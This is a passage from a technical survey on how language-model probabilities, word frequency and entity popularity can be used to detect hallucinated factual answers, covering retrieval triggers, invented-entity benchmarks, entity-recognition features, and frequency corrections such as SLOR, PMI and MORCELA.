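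Scaling down confidence can't help a monitor tell right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order. The best threshold on probability alone sorted 77.1 percent of answers correctly, both before and after isotonic regression, and adding all the popularity measures raised this to 83.7 percent. Adding only the number of shared articles raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. The popularity of the answer, added by itself, raised the share sorted correctly by less than two percentage points.

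Counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both a film and a director is close to looking the fact up, so the count is hardly a measure of fame. The correct directors that the open models named shared a median of 11 to 24 articles with the film, while the incorrect ones shared 0 or 1. For films, the count alone sorted 87.6 percent of answers correctly, compared with 81.9 percent for the model's probability. It did worse than probability on basketball, where Wikipedia has few articles that mention both player and city. Ni and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and that Wikipedia only stands in for training data they could not inspect.

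### Counting names in the training text

Wikipedia page views become a worse substitute for training-data counts as names get rarer. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the open OLMo 3 models. Page views had a rank correlation of 0.76 with these counts overall, but only 0.10 among the rarest entities. The overall figure is somewhat inflated because the sample contained only the rarest and the most frequent entities of each type. For two obscure names, page views are a very weak guide to which one a model has seen more often.

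Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, counted names in the training text directly and used the counts to decide when a model should look something up. Several earlier systems also search for documents partway through an answer, but their triggers read the model itself. FLARE searches when a new sentence contains a token with low probability. DRAGIN combines the entropy at each token with attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token. QuCo-RAG ignores the model's probabilities and makes two checks against the 4-trillion-token corpus behind OLMo 2:

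- Before the model answers, it looks up how often the names in the question appear. If the average is below 1,000, it searches for documents first.
- After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as pairs of names with a relation between them. If the two names never appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, it searches again and has the model rewrite the sentence.

One of the test questions asks for the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*. With DRAGIN, OLMo 2 wrongly named Igor Maslennikov as the director, but the trigger registered low uncertainty. It fired only at "Natalia", the first name of an invented mother, and the system then searched for the wrong director's mother. With QuCo-RAG, the rare film title prompted a search that identified the director as Xawery Żuławski. The model then invented a mother called Anna Żuławski. That name never appears near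 his in the corpus, so the system searched again and found his actual mother, the actress Małgorzata Braunek.

Min and colleagues grouped 1,000 questions from the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark by the average frequency of the names in each question. The table shows the percentage of questions that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered correctly with each system.

| Average frequency of names | Questions | No retrieval | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
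|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 28.2 |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 41.8 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

For names that appear at most 10 times, FLARE and DRAGIN did about as well as no retrieval, while QuCo-RAG gained 10 to 17 points. Min and colleagues conclude that models lack a usable signal of their own uncertainty about rare entities. The comparison can't fully establish this, because QuCo-RAG also searched about twice as often as the other two on these questions and used different queries. Its second check leaves the doubtful name out of the query, so a false name can't misdirect the search. The number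 of searches alone doesn't explain the gain, since a system that searched after every sentence got only about 15 percent right. But a fair test of the triggers would use the same queries for all of them.

In the last two rows, QuCo-RAG gained 17 to 18 points on questions about frequent names, where the frequency check never triggers, so the gain must come from checking pairs of names. On the whole benchmark, removing the pair check lowered the score by 5.1 points, while removing the frequency check lowered it by only 2.5. This fits the earlier finding that the frequency of a fact matters more than the frequency of the names in it.

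Checking pairs of names caught 47 percent of the sentences that a grading model had marked as hallucinated on one benchmark and 52 percent on another. Most of the sentences it missed paired two names that do appear together but stated the wrong relation between them. The check can also raise false alarms when the corpus uses another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Min and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, because they sampled only wrong answers.

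### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks a letter, so the rarity of a name's tokens can't directly affect the answer's probability. This helps separate a preference for famous entities from a preference for common words. Abdallah and colleagues turned 12,210 questions into multiple-choice items and varied how famous the wrong options were. In one version, called the popular trap, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one.

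Abdallah and colleagues report that in the trap, the popularity of the chosen option correlated at −0.88 with being correct, averaged over the 22 models. They also report that when models got a question wrong that they could answer without options, they chose a more popular option 99.8 percent of the time. Neither figure shows much, because every wrong option in the trap was chosen to be more popular than the correct one. Accuracy is a better test, and it was nearly the same with randomly chosen wrong options (42.5 percent) as in the trap (43.8 percent). Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous option can be easy to rule out because it fits the question badly.

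Other results give better evidence that fame has a modest effect on the models' choices. On 874 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 6 to 7 points lower in the trap than with random options. In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one famous entity and two obscure ones. The open models chose the famous entity 34 percent of the time and "None of the above" 11 percent, which leaves about 27 percent for each obscure entity. The models somewhat favored the famous entity, but their failure to reject all three entities was a much bigger problem.

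In the trap, the models' confidence did not indicate when they were wrong. On one of the four question sets, it averaged 0.53 when they chose an obscure option, 0.57 for a moderately popular one and 0.52 for a very popular one. Accuracy in the last group was below 4 percent, mostly because of how the trap works. The flat confidence is more informative, and suggests that fame by itself does not make a model more certain.

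### Names of things that do not exist

An invented name is the extreme case of a rare one, and a model can't have learned any facts about it. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names and technical terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those with no match in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested 21 models and counted every response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

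Six widely used open models accepted invented terms as real 16 percent of the time when asked whether the terms existed. When asked what a term meant, which presupposes that it exists, they supplied a meaning 33 percent of the time. Averages for individual models ranged from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3 percent of invented terms when asked whether they existed but explained 35 percent when asked what they meant. So a model may have enough information to reject a name and still answer as if it were real.

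Models that declined more questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones, so a high rate of declining isn't always a sign of good judgment. Jung and Gonen compared these rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented concepts correlated more strongly with the rate for rare real concepts (0.76) than with the rate for common ones (0.32). Invented names are therefore a reasonable substitute for rare ones in tests of whether models decline. The benchmark doesn't record token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the made-up answers would have looked doubtful to a monitor.

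### Recognizing a name

Models carry information about how familiar a name is. Mozafari and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which entity in each of many pairs is more popular, and used the results to rank the entities. The ranking's correlation with the entities' counts in the training data was 0.80 overall. Among the rarest entities it was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for Wikipedia page views.

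Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this kind of signal inside the models, using sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild that list as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock:

representation ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ × dⱼ + constant

where dⱼ is a direction and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. Many of the directions turn out to correspond to something a person can recognize, and researchers call these features.

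Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active on the last token of known names, minus how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. They picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity, and the best of these were in the middle layers. The "known entity" feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown entity" feature was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

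These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had otherwise declined. The unknown-entity feature seems to work partly by weakening the attention that normally carries facts from the name to the place where the model writes its answer. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

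A monitor could read such a feature directly, and the feature, unlike the probability of the answer, doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. But it detects familiarity with an entity, and a model can be familiar with an entity without knowing the fact in question. The labels don't cleanly separate the two, because a player counts as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets others wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute or fail to recall one it has stored.

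The feature's value at the name can't depend on which fact the prompt asks for, because the model processes the name first and later words can't change what it has already computed. The value is therefore exactly the same in "LeBron James was born in" and "LeBron James's first coach was", even if the model knows only one of the two answers. In a related finding, researchers studying Anthropic's Claude found that it declines to answer by default and that a known-entity feature switches this default off. They suggest that hallucinations often arise when the default is switched off by mistake. This could easily happen when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Ni and colleagues' data on basketball players fit this explanation, since models were more confident about wrong birthplaces when the players were better known.

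## Word frequency in surprisal and the corrections for it

A word's surprisal in context still depends partly on how common the word is in general. Researchers have measured this dependence and tried to remove it by comparing a word's probability in context with its overall frequency. Most of these corrections come from research on grammar, where a rare word is not an error. For factual claims, it is less clear that the effect of frequency should be removed, because models make more mistakes about rare things.

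### How closely surprisal follows frequency

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured the link between word frequency and surprisal for 15,155 English words used as metaphors, such as "prying" in "prying eyes". They were testing whether surprisal predicts how novel people find a metaphor. They computed surprisal with Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. For the smallest size, they also used 154 versions saved at different points in training. They measured frequency by counting how often each word appeared in the text a model had been trained on so far. The table shows rank correlations for some of these models.

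| Pythia model | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million, after 1 training step | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 70 million, after 128 steps | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 70 million, after 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 70 million, fully trained | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 1 billion, fully trained | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 12 billion, fully trained | 0.44 | 0.31 |

After 128 training steps, the model has learned little except which words are common, so its surprisal almost entirely reflects word frequency. It then learns to use context, and the correlation between surprisal and frequency falls to about 0.6 within a few thousand steps and stays there. The final correlation is lower in larger models. Squaring the correlations suggests that frequency accounts for roughly 37 percent of the variation in surprisal ranks in the smallest model and 19 percent in the largest.

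Even a perfect model would show some correlation between word frequency and surprisal, because most contexts leave several words possible and the rare ones are less likely to come next. The correlation therefore reflects both this fact about language and a bias in the models. The fall from 0.61 to 0.44 suggests that at least part of the correlation in the smaller models was avoidable. Momen and Zarrieß also gave the models only the sentence containing the word, and a longer context would probably have weakened the correlation.

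Word frequency alone had a correlation of 0.63 with metaphor novelty and predicted it better than surprisal did in every model. Surprisal came close only at 128 training steps, when it was nearly equivalent to frequency. Momen and Zarrieß warn that when a small or barely trained model seems to match human judgments best, the reason may be frequency rather than human-like use of context.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same early peak in more than 1,400 saved versions of models with three different designs. They predicted each word's log-probability from its frequency, its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, and its 5-gram probability, which is estimated from how often the word follows the same four words in the training text. Together these explained between 86 and 98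 percent of the variance at the peak, depending on the model, and at least half later in training.

Word frequency kept some weight of its own even with the 5-gram probability in the equation. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models still give common words too much probability. But part of that weight may be justified, because most five-word sequences are too rare to count reliably, and a good predictor should then rely partly on overall frequency.

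### Why larger models predict rare words better

According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read less predictable words, so a better language model should predict reading times better. But psychologists noticed that beyond a certain size, larger models do worse. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced this mostly to rare words. They used surprisal from four families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, to predict how long people spent on each word of stories, newspaper editorials, a novel and other short passages. The disadvantage of larger models was greatest in the least frequent fifth of words. The larger models found these words much less surprising than the smaller ones did, and so tended to underestimate how much the words slow people down.

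The difference appears late in training. In the first 256 steps, Pythia models of all sizes mainly learn to predict common words, and their surprisal values are similar up to about step 1,000. From step 2,000 onward, the larger models keep improving while the smaller ones slow down, and by the end the gap is widest on the rarest words. Oh and colleagues also found that surprisal is highest for rare words before any training. Rare words are split into more tokens, and each token adds to the total, so their surprisal is higher even though the model hasn't learned anything about frequency yet. This would also explain the correlation of 0.30 after a single step in the metaphor study.

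To see how larger models predict rare words, Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal on rare words rose in every model, but more in the larger ones, so the larger models had relied more on distant text. Oh and colleagues conclude that larger models also learn stronger associations between nearby words.

In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) give the example of chemical names, which are very rare in text overall but fairly common in scientific articles, so a model that recognizes the kind of article can expect them. On about 100 million tokens of held-out text, the log-probabilities of larger Pythia models fell less steeply than those of smaller ones as tokens became rarer. Bigger models should therefore raise fewer false alarms on rare words, even without a correction for frequency.

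### Dividing by a background probability

The simplest correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of a word's probability in context divided by its overall frequency:

PMI(word; context) = log₂ [P(word | context) / P(word)]

A word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with its context equals its surprisal without any context minus its surprisal in context. For "Ouagadougou" after "The capital of Burkina Faso is", surprisal was about 23 bits without context and 0.07 bits in context, so the PMI is about 23 bits. PMI is 0 if the context doesn't change the word's probability and negative if the context makes the word less likely.

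For a whole sentence, one can add up the PMI of its tokens. Hu and colleagues interpret the total as a log Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another. One hypothesis is that the language model produced the sentence, and the other is that somebody drew the tokens at random from a frequency list. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein introduced in 2012:

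SLOR(sentence) = [log₂ P(sentence) − log₂ P_freq(sentence)] / number of tokens

Here P_freq(sentence) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies. Hu and colleagues pointed out that SLOR is the average PMI between each token and the text before it.

All of these scores have the same form:

score(text) = log₂ P(text | context) − log₂ B(text)

where B is a background probability, meaning how likely the text would be under some simpler account of it. Changing B changes what the correction removes. If B gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the score corrects for length but not for frequency. If B is a smaller language model trained on the same data, the difference removes whatever both models find hard, including rare words and unusual topics, and leaves mostly what only the larger model has learned. Domain conditional PMI, a method for scoring answers to questions,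 uses the answer's probability after a generic prompt. The hallucination detector Focus reweights token probabilities by inverse document frequency, which is high for words that appear in few documents, and some detectors of machine-written text also compare perplexity with a baseline.

### SLOR on two sentences

Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, explain the purpose of SLOR with two equally fluent sentences, "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". A model will usually give the second a lower probability because Tuvalu is a rarer word. The table works through this example with invented numbers, in bits, treating each word as one token and ignoring the full stop.

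| | France | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the first five words in context | 25 | 25 |
| Surprisal of the country in context | 5 | 15 |
| Average surprisal per word | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Surprisal of the first five words by frequency alone | 39 | 39 |
| Surprisal of the country by frequency alone | 13 | 23 |
| SLOR | 3.7 | 3.7 |

For France, the surprisals in context add up to 30 bits and the surprisals by frequency to 52, so SLOR is (52 − 30)/6, or 3.7. For Tuvalu it is (62 − 40)/6, also 3.7, because Tuvalu is 10 bits rarer than France overall and 10 bits more surprising in this sentence.

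A monitor would usually need to score a single claim and not a whole sentence. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* does this for a grammatical construction, by computing SLOR only for the construction's own tokens, given the words before it. (*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) also takes the frequencies from text split up by the same tokenizer, since otherwise the two probabilities would refer to different units.)

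Using PMI to spot doubtful answers has a serious drawback, though, because PMI measures how much the context has raised a word's probability rather than how sure the model is. A word's probability in context can't exceed 1, so its PMI can't exceed the surprisal calculated from its frequency alone. Suppose that "Paris" makes up one in 8,000 words, and that a model gives it a probability of 0.99 as the capital of France. Its PMI is about 13 bits, almost the maximum for that word. If the same model guesses a name that makes up one in 8 million words, with a probability of only 1/16, the PMI of the guess is about 23 − 4, or 19 bits. A monitor that flags low PMI would therefore flag "Paris" before the guess.

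### Tests against human judgments

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 sentences that four computer programs had shortened and people had rated for fluency. SLOR's correlation with the ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.403 for average log-probability, which corrects only for length. When they repeated the test with a model that splits words into fragments, as nearly all of today's language models do, SLOR's advantage shrank from 0.051 to 0.024. They suggest that frequency matters less for fragments, because a rare word often breaks up into fairly common pieces.

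Later results for SLOR are mixed. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews experiments in which he and his colleagues compared models with people's ratings of how natural sentences sound. SLOR was the best score for recurrent networks, an older design, with a correlation of 0.53. For BERT and XLNet, two early transformers that read the words on both sides of a gap, a score that corrected only for length did better than SLOR, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.74. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also reports that SLOR did not perform well with the models tested.

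In an experiment on grammaticality, Hu and colleagues compared five scores: raw log-probability, the Bayes factor against equally likely tokens, the Bayes factor against token frequencies, SLOR, and average log-probability. SLOR and average log-probability did best, although no score exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Those two scores both divide by length, but only SLOR corrects for frequency, so Hu and colleagues credit the improvement to dividing by length.

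Frequency corrections help so little here because they adjust only for how rare the words are. SLOR doesn't correct for content that people seldom have reason to express, such as "The moons emerge". Comparing matched pairs largely cancels out that effect, which is why the models did better on them. Hu and colleagues compared probabilities across many pairs and confirmed that content is the main influence on probability. When the grammatical sentence had a low probability, its ungrammatical partner usually did too.

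A fact-checking monitor could use the same idea to compare a claim with close alternatives, such as the same sentence with a different year. But pairs of claims are harder to match than pairs of grammatical forms, because swapping Tuvalu for France changes both the meaning and the word frequency.

### Fitting the strength of the correction

SLOR assumes that one extra bit of rarity always excuses one extra bit of surprisal. Since larger models depend less on frequency, this can't be right for all of them. Tjuatja and colleagues replaced the assumption with a method called MORCELA, which fits the strength of the correction to each model:

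MORCELA(sentence) = [log P(sentence) − β × log P_freq(sentence) + γ] / number of tokens

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. A smaller β weakens the frequency correction, and a positive γ raises the scores of short sentences compared with long ones. To find the best values, Tjuatja and colleagues used people's ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal.

The best β was below 1 for every model and generally fell as models got larger. It fell from 0.90 at 70 million parameters to 0.65 at 12 billion in the Pythia family, and from 0.74 at 125 million to 0.61 at 30 billion in the OPT family. With a β of 0.65, the correction subtracts only 0.65 bits of surprisal for each extra bit of rarity.

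The France and Tuvalu sentences show how SLOR can favor rare words by correcting too much. "Tuvalu" is 10 bits rarer than "France", but for a model with a β of 0.65, it would typically be only about 6.5 bits more surprising in context. SLOR would still correct for the full 10 bits, giving the Tuvalu sentence a score of 4.3 and the France sentence 3.7, although the two are equally fluent.

With both β and γ fitted, the scores of the largest Pythia models correlated with human ratings at about 0.66. This was 0.17 higher than SLOR and 0.33 higher than raw log-probability, but well short of the 0.86 correlation between two random halves of the raters. Most of the gain over SLOR came from the length term. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, the total squared error was 678 with SLOR, 670 with only β fitted, 545 with only γ fitted, and 499 with both fitted. Frequency and length interact, so fitting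 β helps mainly when γ is also fitted.

These values of β come from people's judgments of how natural English sentences are. They would need to be refitted for another language, and the right value for separating true claims from false ones could be quite different.

### Frequency and training-data detection

Word frequency also complicates tests of whether a model has trained on a particular text. A common method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens, usually the lowest 20 percent, on the theory that a text the model has seen will contain few tokens with very low probability. But an unseen text made up of common words also has few such tokens.

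Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, correct for this with token frequencies from a public corpus, since the real training data is usually secret. Each token gets the score

α = −P(token | context) × log P_freq(token)

and the text's score is the average of α over the first occurrence of each token. Later occurrences don't count because a model easily predicts a word that it has just read. Unlike PMI, this formula multiplies the two quantities instead of dividing one by the other. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a word that makes up one in 20 words of text, and also to a word that makes up one in a million. With natural logarithms, the common word scores 1.5 and the rare one 6.9. Confidently predicting a rare word therefore counts as much better evidence that the model has seen the text. A token that the model considers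 very unlikely scores close to 0, however rare it is.

On excerpts from books, the method raised the AUROC for a version of GPT-3 from 0.639 to 0.725. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, it detected 34 percent of the training texts, compared with 20 percent for Min-K% Prob. On Chinese patents, it raised the AUROC by about 0.05 for two models. On Wikipedia articles, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.02 to +0.01 across four models.

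Only the book results are good evidence for the frequency correction itself. Zhang and colleagues put an upper limit on α to keep a few tokens from dominating the average. The limit was 10 for books, which few tokens reach, but 0.01 for patents and Wikipedia. A word that makes up one in 20 words reaches the lower limit at a probability of only 0.3 percent, and a one-in-a-million word reaches it at 0.07 percent, so above 0.3 percent both count the same. The score is then close to a count of the tokens to which the model did not assign an extremely low probability. The gains on patents may come more from the limit, or from skipping repeated tokens, than from frequency.

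### When improbable answers are more often wrong

All these corrections treat low probability that comes from rarity as noise, but experiments in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) suggest that it can also be a sign that the model is more likely to make mistakes. The probability of the right answer strongly affected the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even on tasks where following a rule gives the single right answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97 percent when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it was not.

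In many of the errors, the output was more probable than the correct answer. When asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that people write much more often. When asked to swap each article with the word before it in a nonsensical string beginning "It few with it", it wrote a more natural sentence beginning "It flew with a few kinds". The probability of the text in the prompt mattered less. GPT-4 encoded probable sentences in the cipher correctly 21 percent of the time and improbable ones 11 percent of the time.

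A year later, the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1 was often much more accurate than earlier models but showed the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, on all four tasks in which the answer's probability varied.

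Current models have mostly overcome some of these difficulties. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) reports a letter-counting test of six models, with an accuracy of 80.3 percent without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a high level of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 was wrong all 100 times without reasoning and right all 100 times with it, while two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. But the test did not compare probable answers with improbable ones, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors still follow probability.

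The experiments by McCoy and colleagues support using surprisal more than they count against correcting it for frequency. They varied the probability of whole strings, and a string can be improbable even if its words are common, as in the article-swapping example, where only the word order is strange. SLOR would still reflect that strange order, because its background probability depends only on which words appear.

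The case against removing frequency from surprisal rests more on studies of long-tail entities, which found that models were less accurate about obscure names than famous ones. A monitor that ignores low probability whenever a name is rare will miss many of the answers that most need checking. Rarity is a reason to be less concerned about low probability when judging grammar, but it may be a reason to be more concerned when checking a factual claim.

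A monitor can treat surprisal and frequency as separate inputs and learn the weight of each from answers that people have marked right or wrong, much as MORCELA learns β from ratings of sentences. The weight on frequency then doesn't have to be chosen in advance, and could turn out to be positive, negative or close to zero. Ni and colleagues tried something similar with popularity on Wikipedia in place of word frequency, and found that the answer's popularity added little to the model's own confidence.

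## One answer in several wordings

A model may strongly favor an answer and still give each wording of it a low probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability a model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable for "whirlpool bath". A wrong answer with one usual wording can therefore beat a right answer with several, as "Kraków" beat "Lviv" and "Lwów" in the example of Lem's birthplace.

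### How a wrong answer wins

Holtzman and colleagues studied multiple-choice tests in which researchers score each option by the probability of its text. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person compares only these four, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. Much of the probability it gives to the right idea goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "puddle" can outscore "whirlpool bath".

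The wording of an option can change which answer a model prefers, even when the fact is easy. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though the model had the same information both times.

### Dividing out the wording

Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain conditional PMI as a remedy. It compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt, such as "the answer is:".

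score(answer) = log₂ [P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt)]

This is ordinary PMI with a generic prompt instead of no context. Holtzman and colleagues chose the prompt because GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic probabilities to answers without context.

The formula can remove the effect of wording completely, under one assumption. Suppose that "whirlpool bath" gets the same share of the probability for baths after the question as after the generic prompt. That share then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving

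P(meaning | question) / P(meaning | generic prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives baths of all kinds a probability of 0.6 after the question, and "whirlpool bath" gets a sixtieth of that, or 0.01. "Puddle" gets 0.05, so it has the higher plain probability. After the generic prompt, baths get 0.003 in total, "whirlpool bath" again gets a sixtieth of that, or 0.00005, and "puddle" gets 0.001. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as likely and "puddle" only 50 times as likely, so the right option has the higher ratio.

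However, the denominator also lowers the score of an answer that is right for many questions, because that answer is already likely after the generic prompt.

Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 in eight sizes. Domain conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 63 to 87 percent of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the science questions of OpenbookQA from 33 to 58 percent. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it lowered accuracy from 74 to 63 percent.

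The formula also corrects for rare words, so these gains don't show that competition between wordings was the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tested for competition separately, using COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One item asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". They reversed it and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". This scores every option on the same string, so wordings cannot compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the log-probability of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 in the reversed version.

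Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability did worse. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Averaged over the eight models, plain probability scored 71.9 percent on the original questions and 72.7 percent on the reversed ones, while domain conditional PMI scored 74.8 percent on the original questions. Reversing the questions to remove the competition therefore raised accuracy only about a quarter as much as PMI did. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which would hide some of the benefit.

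### When competition cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much damage competition could do at most. They add up the probabilities of the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that unlisted wordings could hold. Competition cannot change the model's choice if

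1 − total probability of the options < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 might all belong to other words for a puddle, but that would only bring the total for a puddle to 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the most probable answer. Similarly, when a model answers freely and one wording has a probability above 0.5, all other answers together have less than 0.5, so none can be more probable, however the wordings are grouped.

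Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. When the prompt contained only the question, the models usually gave the answer options a combined probability of less than 10 percent, so competition could have affected most of the answers. When the prompt also listed the options with letters and included one solved example, competition could not have affected the answer for 55 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the model and the set.

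If competition had been hiding right answers, accuracy should have risen as the options gained probability. It did for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, listing the options as text raised their total probability from 3 to 93 percent and accuracy from 34 to 53 percent. But for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict text, the same change on CommonsenseQA raised the total from 2 to 76 percent while accuracy fell from 57 to 35 percent. This shows that a model can put its probability on the listed wordings without getting better at choosing among them. It doesn't show that competition is harmless, because listing the options also changes the task, and OPT may have handled the format poorly.

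Domain conditional PMI helped when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally hurt instruction-tuned models when the prompt listed them. Listing the options already settles the wording, which leaves little for the correction to fix. With one solved example, the correction raised the MMLU accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 48 to 52 percent without options, and lowered it from 65 to 53 percent with lettered options.

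Splitting can also make a model look better than it is. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. When all the wrong solutions followed one false rule, the models preferred the right solution in 47 percent of pairs. With two false rules, this rose to 79 percent, but the right solution's share of the total probability stayed at 48 percent. The two kinds of wrong solution split the remaining probability, so the models usually preferred the right solution to either one alone. Krestnikov first presented the increase as evidence about how models filter out errors, but later withdrew that claim.

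### Probability mass on a concept

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for split probability in free answers. They call all the wordings of one answer a concept, and define the probability mass on a concept as

P_mass(concept) = Σ P(token | question)

where the sum runs over every token that can begin one of those wordings. To find these tokens, they took the answers that two trivia datasets accept as correct, usually 5 to 20 per question. They added versions with different capitalization and with a leading space, then kept the first token of each, which usually left 12 to 20 tokens. Adding up such variants is common practice. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) does it for four forms of each word, while *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* tries to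 avoid the problem by keeping the format of its prompts consistent. Because P_mass requires the right answer in advance, it can help explain errors but can't serve as a monitor.

In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The table shows the probabilities of the first token.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 |
| C | 0.131 |
| St | 0.115 |
| Other tokens that can begin the right answer | 0.011 |
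| **Right answer in total** | **0.501** |
| Mos (as in "Moscow") | 0.312 |

Greedy decoding picks "Mos" because no single token of the right answer has a probability above 0.244. "Saint" has a surprisal of 2.0 bits and "Mos" has 1.7, but the right answer as a whole has only 1.0.

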